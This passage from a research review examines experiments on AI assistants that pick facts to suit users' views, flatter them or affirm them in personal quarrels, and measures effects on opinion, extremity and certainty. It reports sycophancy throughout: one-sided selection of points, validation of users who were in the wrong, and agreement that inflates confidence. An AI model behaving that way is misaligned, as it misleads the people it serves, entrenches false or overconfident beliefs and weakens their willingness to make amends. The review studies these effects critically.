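Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to five versions of the assistant. The table shows four of them.

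| How the assistant chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess (8-10-12 for "goes up by 2") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, with no instructions about which triples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess (2-8-14 for "goes up by 2") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The fifth version had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but none about which triples to choose, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule.

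The default assistant's results were statistically equivalent to those of the assistant that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, within the fairly wide margins that Batista and Griffiths set. They conclude from this similarity that the default model was also choosing examples to fit people's guesses. Counting how many of its triples fitted those guesses would be more direct evidence.

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the default assistant. Contradicting people's guesses worked much less well. People whose guesses were contradicted did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose guesses were confirmed, and their advantage over the default group was only just significant in a one-sided test. The example in the table suggests why. The triple 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but not "even numbers in increasing order", whereas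 three random even numbers will usually be out of order, which rules out both. This fits the derivation, in which the user reaches the truth by seeing a fair sample of the world, because an assistant that opposes whatever the user says still chooses what to show based on the user's guess.

The default assistant raised confidence by only 5.4 points out of 100. Most of the gap between the default and random groups comes from the random group's large fall in confidence, which is hard to interpret because people rated the rule they had just written down in each round, and that rule could be new. Somebody might rate "goes up by 2" at 80, see 14-6-38, switch to a wild guess and rate that at 20. The data would show a fall of 60 points, even though this person's confidence in any one belief never fell by that much. The rise of 9.5 points among people whose guesses the assistant confirmed is easier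 to read as reinforcement, because they had little reason to change their guess. Asking everyone to rate their first guess again in the last round would have resolved this ambiguity.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed. People who felt lost may have been more likely to leave. But the dropout can't explain the main result. If everyone who left the random group had stayed as confident as they were at the start, the average fall would still have been about 48 points. And if a fifth of that group had left before giving a final answer, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 24 per cent.

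A bigger problem is how much the task differs from a contested question. Nobody arrives with a view about a rule for three numbers, and a typical participant finished the whole study in about five minutes. A single triple can also prove a guess wrong, but no single fact can prove support for rent control wrong, because someone who hears an awkward fact about a policy can doubt it, decide that it matters little or blame bad implementation. Batista and Griffiths note that the effect on political beliefs could be weaker, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such topics.

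### Do ordinary assistants choose what to mention in this way?

Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why a model might choose examples that fit a user's guess without being told to. It may treat the guess as a request for support, or training on human approval may have favoured agreement. Other researchers have studied how models select information about real or more realistic questions.

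*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users with various political outlooks. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. Depending on the user's outlook, the assistants recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and moved most for users with extreme views. Simulated users may, however, reveal their politics more consistently than real ones do.

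Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, asked leading questions on debated topics to AI tools that search the web and write long reports. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. By this measure, 54.7 per cent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8 per cent from the equivalent mode of Microsoft's Copilot. Many answers therefore lacked one side of the debate, but an answer that only contradicted the questioner would count as one-sided too. The measure is also lenient, because the answer Marcus got, with four points for and one against, would pass as balanced.

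Models that search the web can also miss one side of the evidence before they start writing. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in artificial settings with balanced sets of documents for a correct and a wrong answer. When the user suggested the wrong answer before the search, accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the drop varied widely between models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 mainly retrieved the wrong documents. Qwen3-Next, a Chinese open model, mostly found the relevant documents but was much less likely to open them. Other models opened the documents and still reached the wrong answer.

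This experiment can't separate deference to the user from a simpler cause. The search tool matched words, so a query that repeated the user's words would bring up documents containing them. A user who read only the final answer couldn't notice either problem.

### Selected facts and flattery

If selection is what raises certainty, then facts chosen to fit a person's view should raise it more than praise does. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, separated the effects of the two in experiments on political topics. One-sided presentation of facts accounted for the increase in people's extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. These experiments are closer to the question about contested beliefs than the number task is, and the results are consistent.

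A preregistered experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied facts and flattery independently. People used an AI to search for information about ranked-choice voting, where voters rank candidates by preference. The AI gave them information slanted for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant affected attitudes strongly, and the sycophantic tone affected them less. Because the slant did not depend on what people already thought, its effect is persuasion rather than entrenchment. The experiment shows that choosing what to mention can change minds on an unfamiliar subject, where people know few facts to weigh against the ones they are given.

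Marcus could protect himself if he knew that the assistant had picked its points to suit him, but users may not notice. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Even knowing that selection is possible may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose which ones, and found that it could still make a perfectly rational user confident in something false. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were fooled less often, but some still were. These informed users found it harder to detect a chatbot that selected true facts than one that made things up.

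### Searching by chat

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) describes an early experiment on how assistants and users together narrow what people see. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research and write a short essay on a controversial topic: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chat system built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, roughly balanced between the two sides, and the researchers instructed the chat system to stay neutral.

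Sharma and colleagues measured the share of queries that leaned towards the person's existing view, minus the share that leaned against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 with chat. Since people made about three and a half queries each, the chat figure amounts to roughly one more query leaning towards the person's view than against it for every two people. This may be partly because longer, more conversational questions leave more room for opinions.

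The comparison makes search engines look more neutral than they are in use, because people who search the web also choose which results to open. People in the search-engine group clicked on an average of 4.5 links to articles on their own side and 3.3 links to articles on the other side. Chat users largely don't make that choice, because the assistant combines the documents into one answer, so we can't tell from queries alone which group took in the more one-sided information.

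People's positions did not change detectably in any group, and their essays were equally slanted. But when they read two new articles, one on each side, the chat groups favoured the article on their own side more strongly than the web search group did. The gap in agreement between the two articles was 0.8 points on a five-point scale after web search and 1.8 to 1.9 after chat. Sharma and colleagues, who did not measure certainty, treat this larger gap as a sign of polarization. It is closer to biased assimilation, since positions had not detectably changed, and it could matter later if it makes people harder to persuade with good evidence.

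In a second experiment, another 148 people used a chat system that the researchers had slanted towards or against each person's view, through both the documents available to it and its instructions for writing answers. People's own queries became much more one-sided when the system favoured their view. The difference rose to 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the neutral system and 12 per cent for the opposing one. The assistant's choices and the user's questions can therefore reinforce each other. One person, for example, accepted the assistant's offer and asked to hear the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

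People's positions moved 0.27 points further towards the side they started on after they used the agreeing system, and did not move after they used the neutral one. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have contributed to the difference in movement. People did not rate the agreeing system as significantly more biased than the neutral one, although they noticed when a system opposed their views.

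Later studies have mixed results on whether chat makes people's questions more one-sided. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* found only limited evidence that people favoured their own side in the prompts they wrote to ChatGPT, in two samples of over 500 people each. They did favour it when they chose from a list of arguments. Answers that went against people's views made them look for more information on their own side, which differs from the effect Sharma and colleagues found. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a similar narrowing outside politics. People looking for live events through an AI chat saw a smaller part of the catalogue, partly because they asked for what they expected it to contain.

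*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), the most direct later comparison, found no sign that chat reinforces beliefs more than search does. The study had 194 people look into one of four topics, such as school uniforms or banning bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Attitudes strengthened in 16.3 per cent of chatbot users and 17.7 per cent of search users, and weakened in 12.2 and 11.5 per cent respectively. Average certainty afterwards was 4.37 out of 5 with the chatbot and 4.36 with the search engine.

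These comparisons were exploratory, and the sample was too small to rule out modest differences. Yu and colleagues also measured certainty only after the task, so they could compare the two tools but not tell whether either had made people more certain. In their logs, both tools generally covered the topics well. On the sampling account, a chatbot should entrench users least when its coverage is good, because they see something close to a fair sample of the arguments.

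## What do ordinary assistants do to opinions and choices?

Experiments have found that default assistants have small and mixed effects on people's opinions and choices. These assistants mention more points for the user's side than against it, so we might expect them to make people surer of what they already thought. After Americans talked to ordinary models about public policy, their opinions may have spread slightly further apart. But when people consulted a model about a decision, those who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices, even though the model favoured each person's side.

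### Opinions on public policy

Hewitt and colleagues used the deliberative poll as their standard for judging whether an AI's influence on opinion is good. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey everyone again. Average opinion often changes, and on complex policy questions the two sides can move closer together.

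DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals on twelve topics, taken from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some proposals concern taxes, benefits, energy or voting, such as a wealth tax on the richest taxpayers or a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. Half of the topics concern chatbots, for example how human-like they should be. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel.

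In the policy discussions, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Users could send or edit a ready-made opening message, which asked the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their views but did not say what those views were. Conversations averaged ten minutes and 6.6 user messages.

Afterwards, 44 per cent of people said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings of a proposal changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that is noise because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, but the travel group showed no such pattern. The pattern also held when people were grouped by political party and, for the chatbot questions, by starting attitude. The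 groups seem to have shifted in the same direction, as they would if persuaded, although nobody had asked the models to persuade them.

However, opinions became more spread out after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread on each proposal by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. It rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas in the deliberative polls it had fallen by about 0.13.

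Suppose the standard deviation was 3 points beforehand. It would rise by 0.11 if everyone moved about 4 per cent further from the average, so that somebody who started 3 points away ended up 3.11 points away.

The spread of answers rose significantly from before to after the conversations (p < 0.01), but the travel group is the better comparison, because answers could also spread out when people consider the same questions twice. The difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). A difference at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if discussing policy affected the spread no more than discussing travel did. This is weak evidence that the conversations pushed opinions apart, and the lack of significance is not evidence that they had no such effect.

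The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions grew by 0.03 points, which was not a detectable change (p = 0.71). In the deliberative polls, it had shrunk by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues preregistered the analysis of spread as exploratory but added the party comparison later.

They suggest that sycophancy might explain why the chats failed to bring people's views closer together, but their analysis does not confirm this. A simpler explanation is that a deliberative poll, unlike a chat, puts people in a room with others who disagree with them. The polls also had different participants, recruited years earlier, so people were not randomly assigned to a poll or a chat.

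The choice of model made little difference to people's opinions, but it did affect how they felt about the conversation. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. How much users like a model may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences their views.

The experiment can't show whether anyone became entrenched. It did not measure certainty, and the spread of opinion can rise without entrenchment, for instance when only some people change their minds.

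### Choices drew closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested more directly whether people who lean in opposite directions end up further apart after a chat. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, working out a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation.

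After reading about a problem, people said which way they were leaning. A random draw then determined whether they decided immediately, talked to an ordinary assistant for about three minutes, or talked to a more sycophantic one. Everyone did some tasks each way. The ordinary assistant ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions to chat in a friendly way and keep its replies short. By default, the opening message told it which way the user was leaning, but users could edit that message.

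Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the assistant took the user's side by listing 201 considerations, each favouring one choice or the other. For example, in a task about how many dull counting jobs to take on for 25 cents each, the good hourly wage favours more jobs and the boredom favours fewer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read about 10,000 conversations and marked which considerations the assistant had raised. Human research assistants rated a random subset, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

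The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Users' questions could explain part of this gap, but it was still 23 points in the assistant's replies to the ready-made opening messages, before any user had asked a follow-up question. Most of the slant therefore seems to come from the assistant. Overall, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the user's side, which means it gave 63 per cent more arguments for than against.

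People nevertheless moved away from their initial leaning. Those who leaned towards the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who leaned towards the lower option chose 0.10 higher. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat with the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap was narrower in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed even marginal evidence of a wider gap.

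The figure of 0.22 probably somewhat overstates how far people's thinking converged. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who wavered could only switch to the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's confidence instead of their choices for those tasks, the narrowing fell to between 0.13 and 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

The result is also less certain for the tasks most like contested questions. In the tasks with a moral or social side, including sharing money and judging the inflation policy, the estimated narrowing was 0.07, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the larger effect in the other tasks.

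Before revealing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 per cent correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people's choices apart. Only six experts predicted what the experiment found, which was that the chats brought choices together while sycophancy worked in the opposite direction.

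### Why a one-sided answer can moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant brings up things users had overlooked, and that this outweighs its bias towards the side users already favour. Someone who leans one way has probably thought less about the reasons for the other side, so even a few of those reasons may matter more than a longer list of familiar ones.

The same slanted answer can strengthen Marcus's belief or nearly reverse it, depending on what he already knew. His confidence rose from 60 to 86 per cent after he heard five points for rent control and three against, assuming all eight were new to him. If he already knew the five supporting points when he settled on 60 per cent, only the three opposing points should move him. Each halves his odds, so they fall from 1.5 to 1.5 ÷ 2³, or about 0.19, a probability of 16 per cent.

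In one conversation from the counting task, for example, the user was leaning towards taking on more jobs. The ordinary assistant agreed that this could boost their earnings, but warned them not to overcommit because repetitive work can feel longer than expected. It later raised boredom and stress as well. In another conversation, the more sycophantic assistant gave a user who was leaning towards fewer jobs only reasons to take on fewer.

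Conlon and Schwardmann offer two further explanations. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to the other side. People may also discount the assistant's enthusiasm, as an employer discounts top marks from a school that gives them to everybody.

Some of their evidence supports the idea that people were learning. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax bill, chatting with the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing was also larger when people had initially misunderstood the task (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19), though that difference could be due to chance.

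The chat may have caused the narrowing simply by giving people more time to think, since those who had no chat went straight on to their decision. Conlon and Schwardmann argue against this because the narrowing was no greater in tasks where people took longer, and was smaller when the assistant was more one-sided. These results show that what the assistant wrote mattered, but they don't rule out some effect of thinking time. A comparison group who thought alone for three minutes would have tested this better.

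*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued for nothing. In the study, 1,173 Americans considered a policy, such as requiring Medicaid recipients to work, before discussing it in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a strictly neutral chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others spent seven minutes alone writing answers to similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Those who talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, whereas the others changed theirs only after it. This suggests that talking to an assistant that supplies no arguments can affect people in a way that spending the same time writing alone does not. But a chatbot with such detailed instructions is very different from a default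 assistant.

### More agreement cancels the moderation

The more sycophantic assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had one extra instruction, to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning and in their reasons. Of the considerations it raised, 77 per cent supported the user, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary assistant. People who talked to it made choices about as far apart as people who had no chat, so the extra agreement removed the ordinary assistant's moderating effect but did not push choices apart.

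With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.1 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it at all. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 had, if anything, moderated people more than GPT-4o had. A newer model is therefore not automatically safer or more dangerous in this respect, and the instructions a company gives it may matter more than how new it is.

To check whether their ordinary assistant was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as one-sided as the assistant with the extra instruction, and about two thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary one. They found no significant trend towards greater one-sidedness among models released since 2024.

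Users did not seem to want more agreement either. They rated the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, but the differences were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They also judged each assistant after only a few minutes, and might feel differently about one that had agreed with them about something important for months.

### Does greater confidence count as entrenchment?

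People moved away from their initial leaning but became surer of their final choices. For example, after deciding how much to send to a stranger, participants rated how certain they were that an amount within ten cents of theirs was the best decision for them. A chat with the ordinary assistant raised such certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks without one.

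This is entrenchment only if the belief that became stronger is one the person already held. If someone meant to send almost nothing, settled on a dollar after the chat and feels sure about that amount, they have become confident in a new view.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants in the same task how certain they were that the right amount was above or below $1.50. If the chat had entrenched people, those who initially leaned towards a large amount and those who leaned towards a small one should have moved further apart on this question. After chatting with the ordinary assistant, people were surer of what they had decided, but no surer that their first inclination had been right. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, depending on the statistical adjustments, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

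Good advice should raise both accuracy and confidence, but both can rise and still leave people overconfident. Suppose a group gets 50 per cent of answers right and is 60 per cent sure on average. After a chat, it gets 55 per cent right and is 70 per cent sure. Its overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 15. The similar figures for accuracy (0.12) and certainty (0.14) do not rule this out, because the first is in units of error and the second in units of confidence. To check, researchers would have to compare how often people are right with how often they expect to be.

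No such check is possible for the 23 tasks without a correct answer. The rise in certainty there could mean that people understood their own preferences better or that they felt reassured.

Results from the more sycophantic assistant make that second possibility worth taking seriously. In those 23 tasks, it raised people's certainty in their choice by 0.19 standard deviations, significantly more than the ordinary assistant's 0.12. It did not improve people's accuracy more than the ordinary assistant did, and may well have improved it less. It reduced errors by 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the adjustments, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary assistant.

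It also moved people's confidence in their original leanings further apart, by 0.12 standard deviations, but not their choices. This is the clearest sign of entrenchment in the experiment, and a researcher who recorded only choices would have missed it. The ordinary assistant had no such effect.

### Learning about politics

Decisions about small sums of money may be a poor guide to politics, where people often already have firm views and some idea of the arguments. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes towards four highly polarized political issues. Other researchers have compared chatbots with the search engines that people would otherwise use.

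For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote. They then ran experiments on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy.

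In the main experiment, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements, researched two of the topics, and rated all the statements again. The two topics they had not researched served as a comparison. Some people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used a search engine. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by nearly the same amount in both groups. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, concluded that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse".

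The claim that the tools were equally effective is slightly stronger than the data support. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range extends past both limits. A chatbot could plausibly have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

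A second experiment, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. The researchers detected no difference in how much people learned. That result is reassuring about average knowledge but is a poor test for entrenchment, because opposite movements by believers and doubters can cancel out.

The experiments included a measure called "extremism", which counted how often people crossed from one side of a 1-to-7 scale to the other. It did not count someone who became more extreme by moving from 5 to 7. The dividing line was 3.5, although the midpoint of the scale is 4, so a neutral answer counted as mild agreement. The experiments found no difference on this measure, but this is weak evidence that opinions did not become more extreme.

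Luettgau and colleagues did not ask people how certain they were. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey did measure confidence, using two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without any help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from people who used Google in either respect. However, confidence in newly learned facts is different from confidence in an old opinion, just as certainty about a final choice is different from certainty about an initial leaning.

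### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In the main British experiment, researching a topic also changed people's political opinions. They came to agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was about as large among people who used a search engine, so a political lean specific to chatbots probably doesn't explain it. It may have come from the evidence on these topics, or from a lean that chatbots and websites share.

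In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) isolated the AI's contribution by comparing its writing with Wikipedia's. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries of both events. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write either as a historian and teacher or with a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

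Afterwards, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Compared with Wikipedia's account, the default account moved readers' opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one did. The difference was small (0.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations), but it came from reading two short texts with no stated political purpose. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, with or without the instruction to write as a historian.

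This is persuasion rather than entrenchment, so readers on both sides should move the same way. Shu and colleagues found that the deliberately liberal account moved liberals, moderates and conservatives left by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points). The default account's effect was too small to detect within any one group. Only the conservative account, which the model had been instructed to slant, showed signs of working mainly on people who already agreed with it, since its effect was significant among conservatives alone.

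People in this experiment read a fixed text and could not ask questions or reveal their politics, so the model could not adapt to them. This isolates the effect of the model's own lean, but leaves out most of what happens in a chat. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that in actual conversations about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, models presented views favourable to Biden and shifted people's voting preferences towards him.

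### Position, extremity and certainty

The table sets out what the experiments with default assistants found on each of these.

| Study | Position | Extremity or distance between people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Average opinion moved in the same direction as in deliberative polls | Spread rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points out of 10, not significantly more than after a travel chat | Not measured |
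| Conlon and Schwardmann | People moved back from their initial leaning | Gap between opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations | Higher for the final choice, but not for the initial leaning |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Moved towards progressive statements, as with search | Only changes of side counted | Not measured |
| Shu and colleagues | 0.1 points out of 5 more liberal than after Wikipedia | Not measured | Not measured |

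The evidence is fairly consistent that ordinary assistants can move people's opinions a little in a shared direction. In some cases, a search engine does the same.

The two studies in the table that measured how far apart people were seem to conflict. The simplest explanation is that the spread among Hewitt and colleagues' participants rose partly by chance, or because people changed their minds by different amounts. Another is that the topics differ. Few people have thought about how much of $3 to send to a stranger when the money might get lost, so even a slanted assistant can easily tell them something new. But many people have already heard the main objections to their view of a wealth tax, and hearing them again may not move them much.

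Sycophancy is a less convincing explanation for the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant could usually tell from the first message which way the user was leaning, so it could agree from the start. In DeliberationBench, the opening message revealed no position, although users could mention one later. If sycophancy were the main reason opinions moved apart, the effect should have been larger in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

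Researchers could test the effect of subject matter by asking people which arguments they already know, then having the same assistant discuss unfamiliar decisions with some of them and familiar political disputes with others. People who already knew the opposing arguments should moderate their views less.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about certainty. Of the four studies in the table, only Conlon and Schwardmann's measured how certain people were, and mostly about decisions they had first encountered a few minutes earlier. If a default assistant made people surer of their political views without changing those views, the other three experiments would not have shown it.

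## Can an agreeable assistant entrench beliefs?

An assistant told to agree can make users more extreme and more certain, but doesn't always. In the most direct test, a short chat raised both by a few points out of 100. In another large experiment, GPT-4 failed to strengthen people's political views when told to do so. Disagreement seems to lower certainty more consistently than agreement raises it.

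Ordinary assistants lean only moderately towards the user, so any entrenchment they cause may be too small for most experiments to detect. Researchers can deliberately vary how much an assistant agrees to see what stronger sycophancy might do. If strong agreement has little effect, milder agreement probably has little effect too.

### Agreement about gun control

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and flattery, comes closest to a direct test. The researchers measured extremity and certainty before and after the conversation, and had a comparison group who talked to a chatbot about something else.

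In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate the person's perspective, another had instructions to question it, and a third had no instructions. A comparison group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. A second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

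*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the group that talked about pets. In Nadia's example, an agreeing chatbot with these effects would move her position from 70 to about 73 and her certainty from 60 to 64.

The chatbot without instructions is the closest to everyday use. The researchers had predicted that it would also make people more extreme, but the effect was not significant. Conlon and Schwardmann's summary that standard models had no effect is slightly too strong. Even the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by less than three points, so the experiment might well have missed a rise of one point. Agreement had a larger effect on certainty than on extremity, but the sources here don't show whether the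 chatbot without instructions made people more certain. Iyer gives its result only for extremity, and the paper's abstract does not mention it.

Iyer concludes that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. It may have agreed with people but given them enough new information to cancel the effect of agreeing, as the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment apparently did. Counting the arguments for and against in the transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

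People who talked about pets spent no time on gun control, so the mere thought effect could explain part of the rise after the agreeable chat. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because people who discussed gun control with the uninstructed chatbot also thought about the issue and did not become significantly more extreme.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, left out the uninstructed chatbot. It used two versions of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, one that gave facts and one that only validated or challenged the person. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, the two groups did not detectably differ. This is good evidence that the facts mattered, but the difference could have arisen because supporting facts made people more extreme, opposing facts made them more moderate,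 or both.

### Being told you were right in a quarrel

The effects look much larger when people ask about their own disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

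Afterwards, people rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. Those who were affirmed scored 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.04 higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or try to improve the situation, by 0.49 points in the real disputes. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had met with disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been affirmed.

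The affirming model in the live chats endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the result is more relevant to ordinary use than the results of most tests of deliberate agreement.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, not with no conversation, so some of the gap must be due to the effect of disapproval. In the gun control experiment, comparing the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots directly would have shown a difference of about 4.96 points in extremity, only 2.68 of which came from agreement. If the same split applied to the real quarrels, affirmation would account for about 0.56 of the 1.04 points. The true split could be quite different, and this design cannot measure it.

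Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline because people often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval. A control group that didn't chat would have avoided this problem.

An increase in conviction after affirmation is hard to justify, whatever its size, because an adviser who would take almost anybody's side provides little evidence about who was right. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so users may have missed the considerations most likely to change their minds. Knowing that an AI had written the reply did not reduce its effect, even though people trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a human.

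### Refusing to judge

If people take neutral replies as approval, an assistant might strengthen their views just by declining to comment. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 people who discussed moral dilemmas with GPT-4o in Korean. In one dilemma, participants had to decide whether to report a friend who had confessed to a crime that an innocent person was suspected of.

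Before and after each conversation, participants chose what to do and rated their confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. Each participant talked to three versions of the assistant, with a different dilemma each time. One version praised their choice and criticized the alternative. Another avoided disagreement and stressed that the decision was theirs, with replies such as "whatever you choose is valid". The third set out both sides and asked challenging questions.

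Confidence rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after noncommittal replies and 4.7 after challenging ones. The noncommittal assistant argued for nothing and offered no praise, yet it raised confidence almost as much as praise did. Choices changed in only three of 93 sessions. In interviews, most people said the noncommittal assistant seemed insincere, but some took its replies as tacit approval.

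The sample is small, and no control group spent the same time thinking alone, so it is unclear how much of each rise the assistant caused. The 4.7-point rise may also be partly legitimate, since some participants said answering the challenging questions had refined their position.

### An assistant that puts accuracy first

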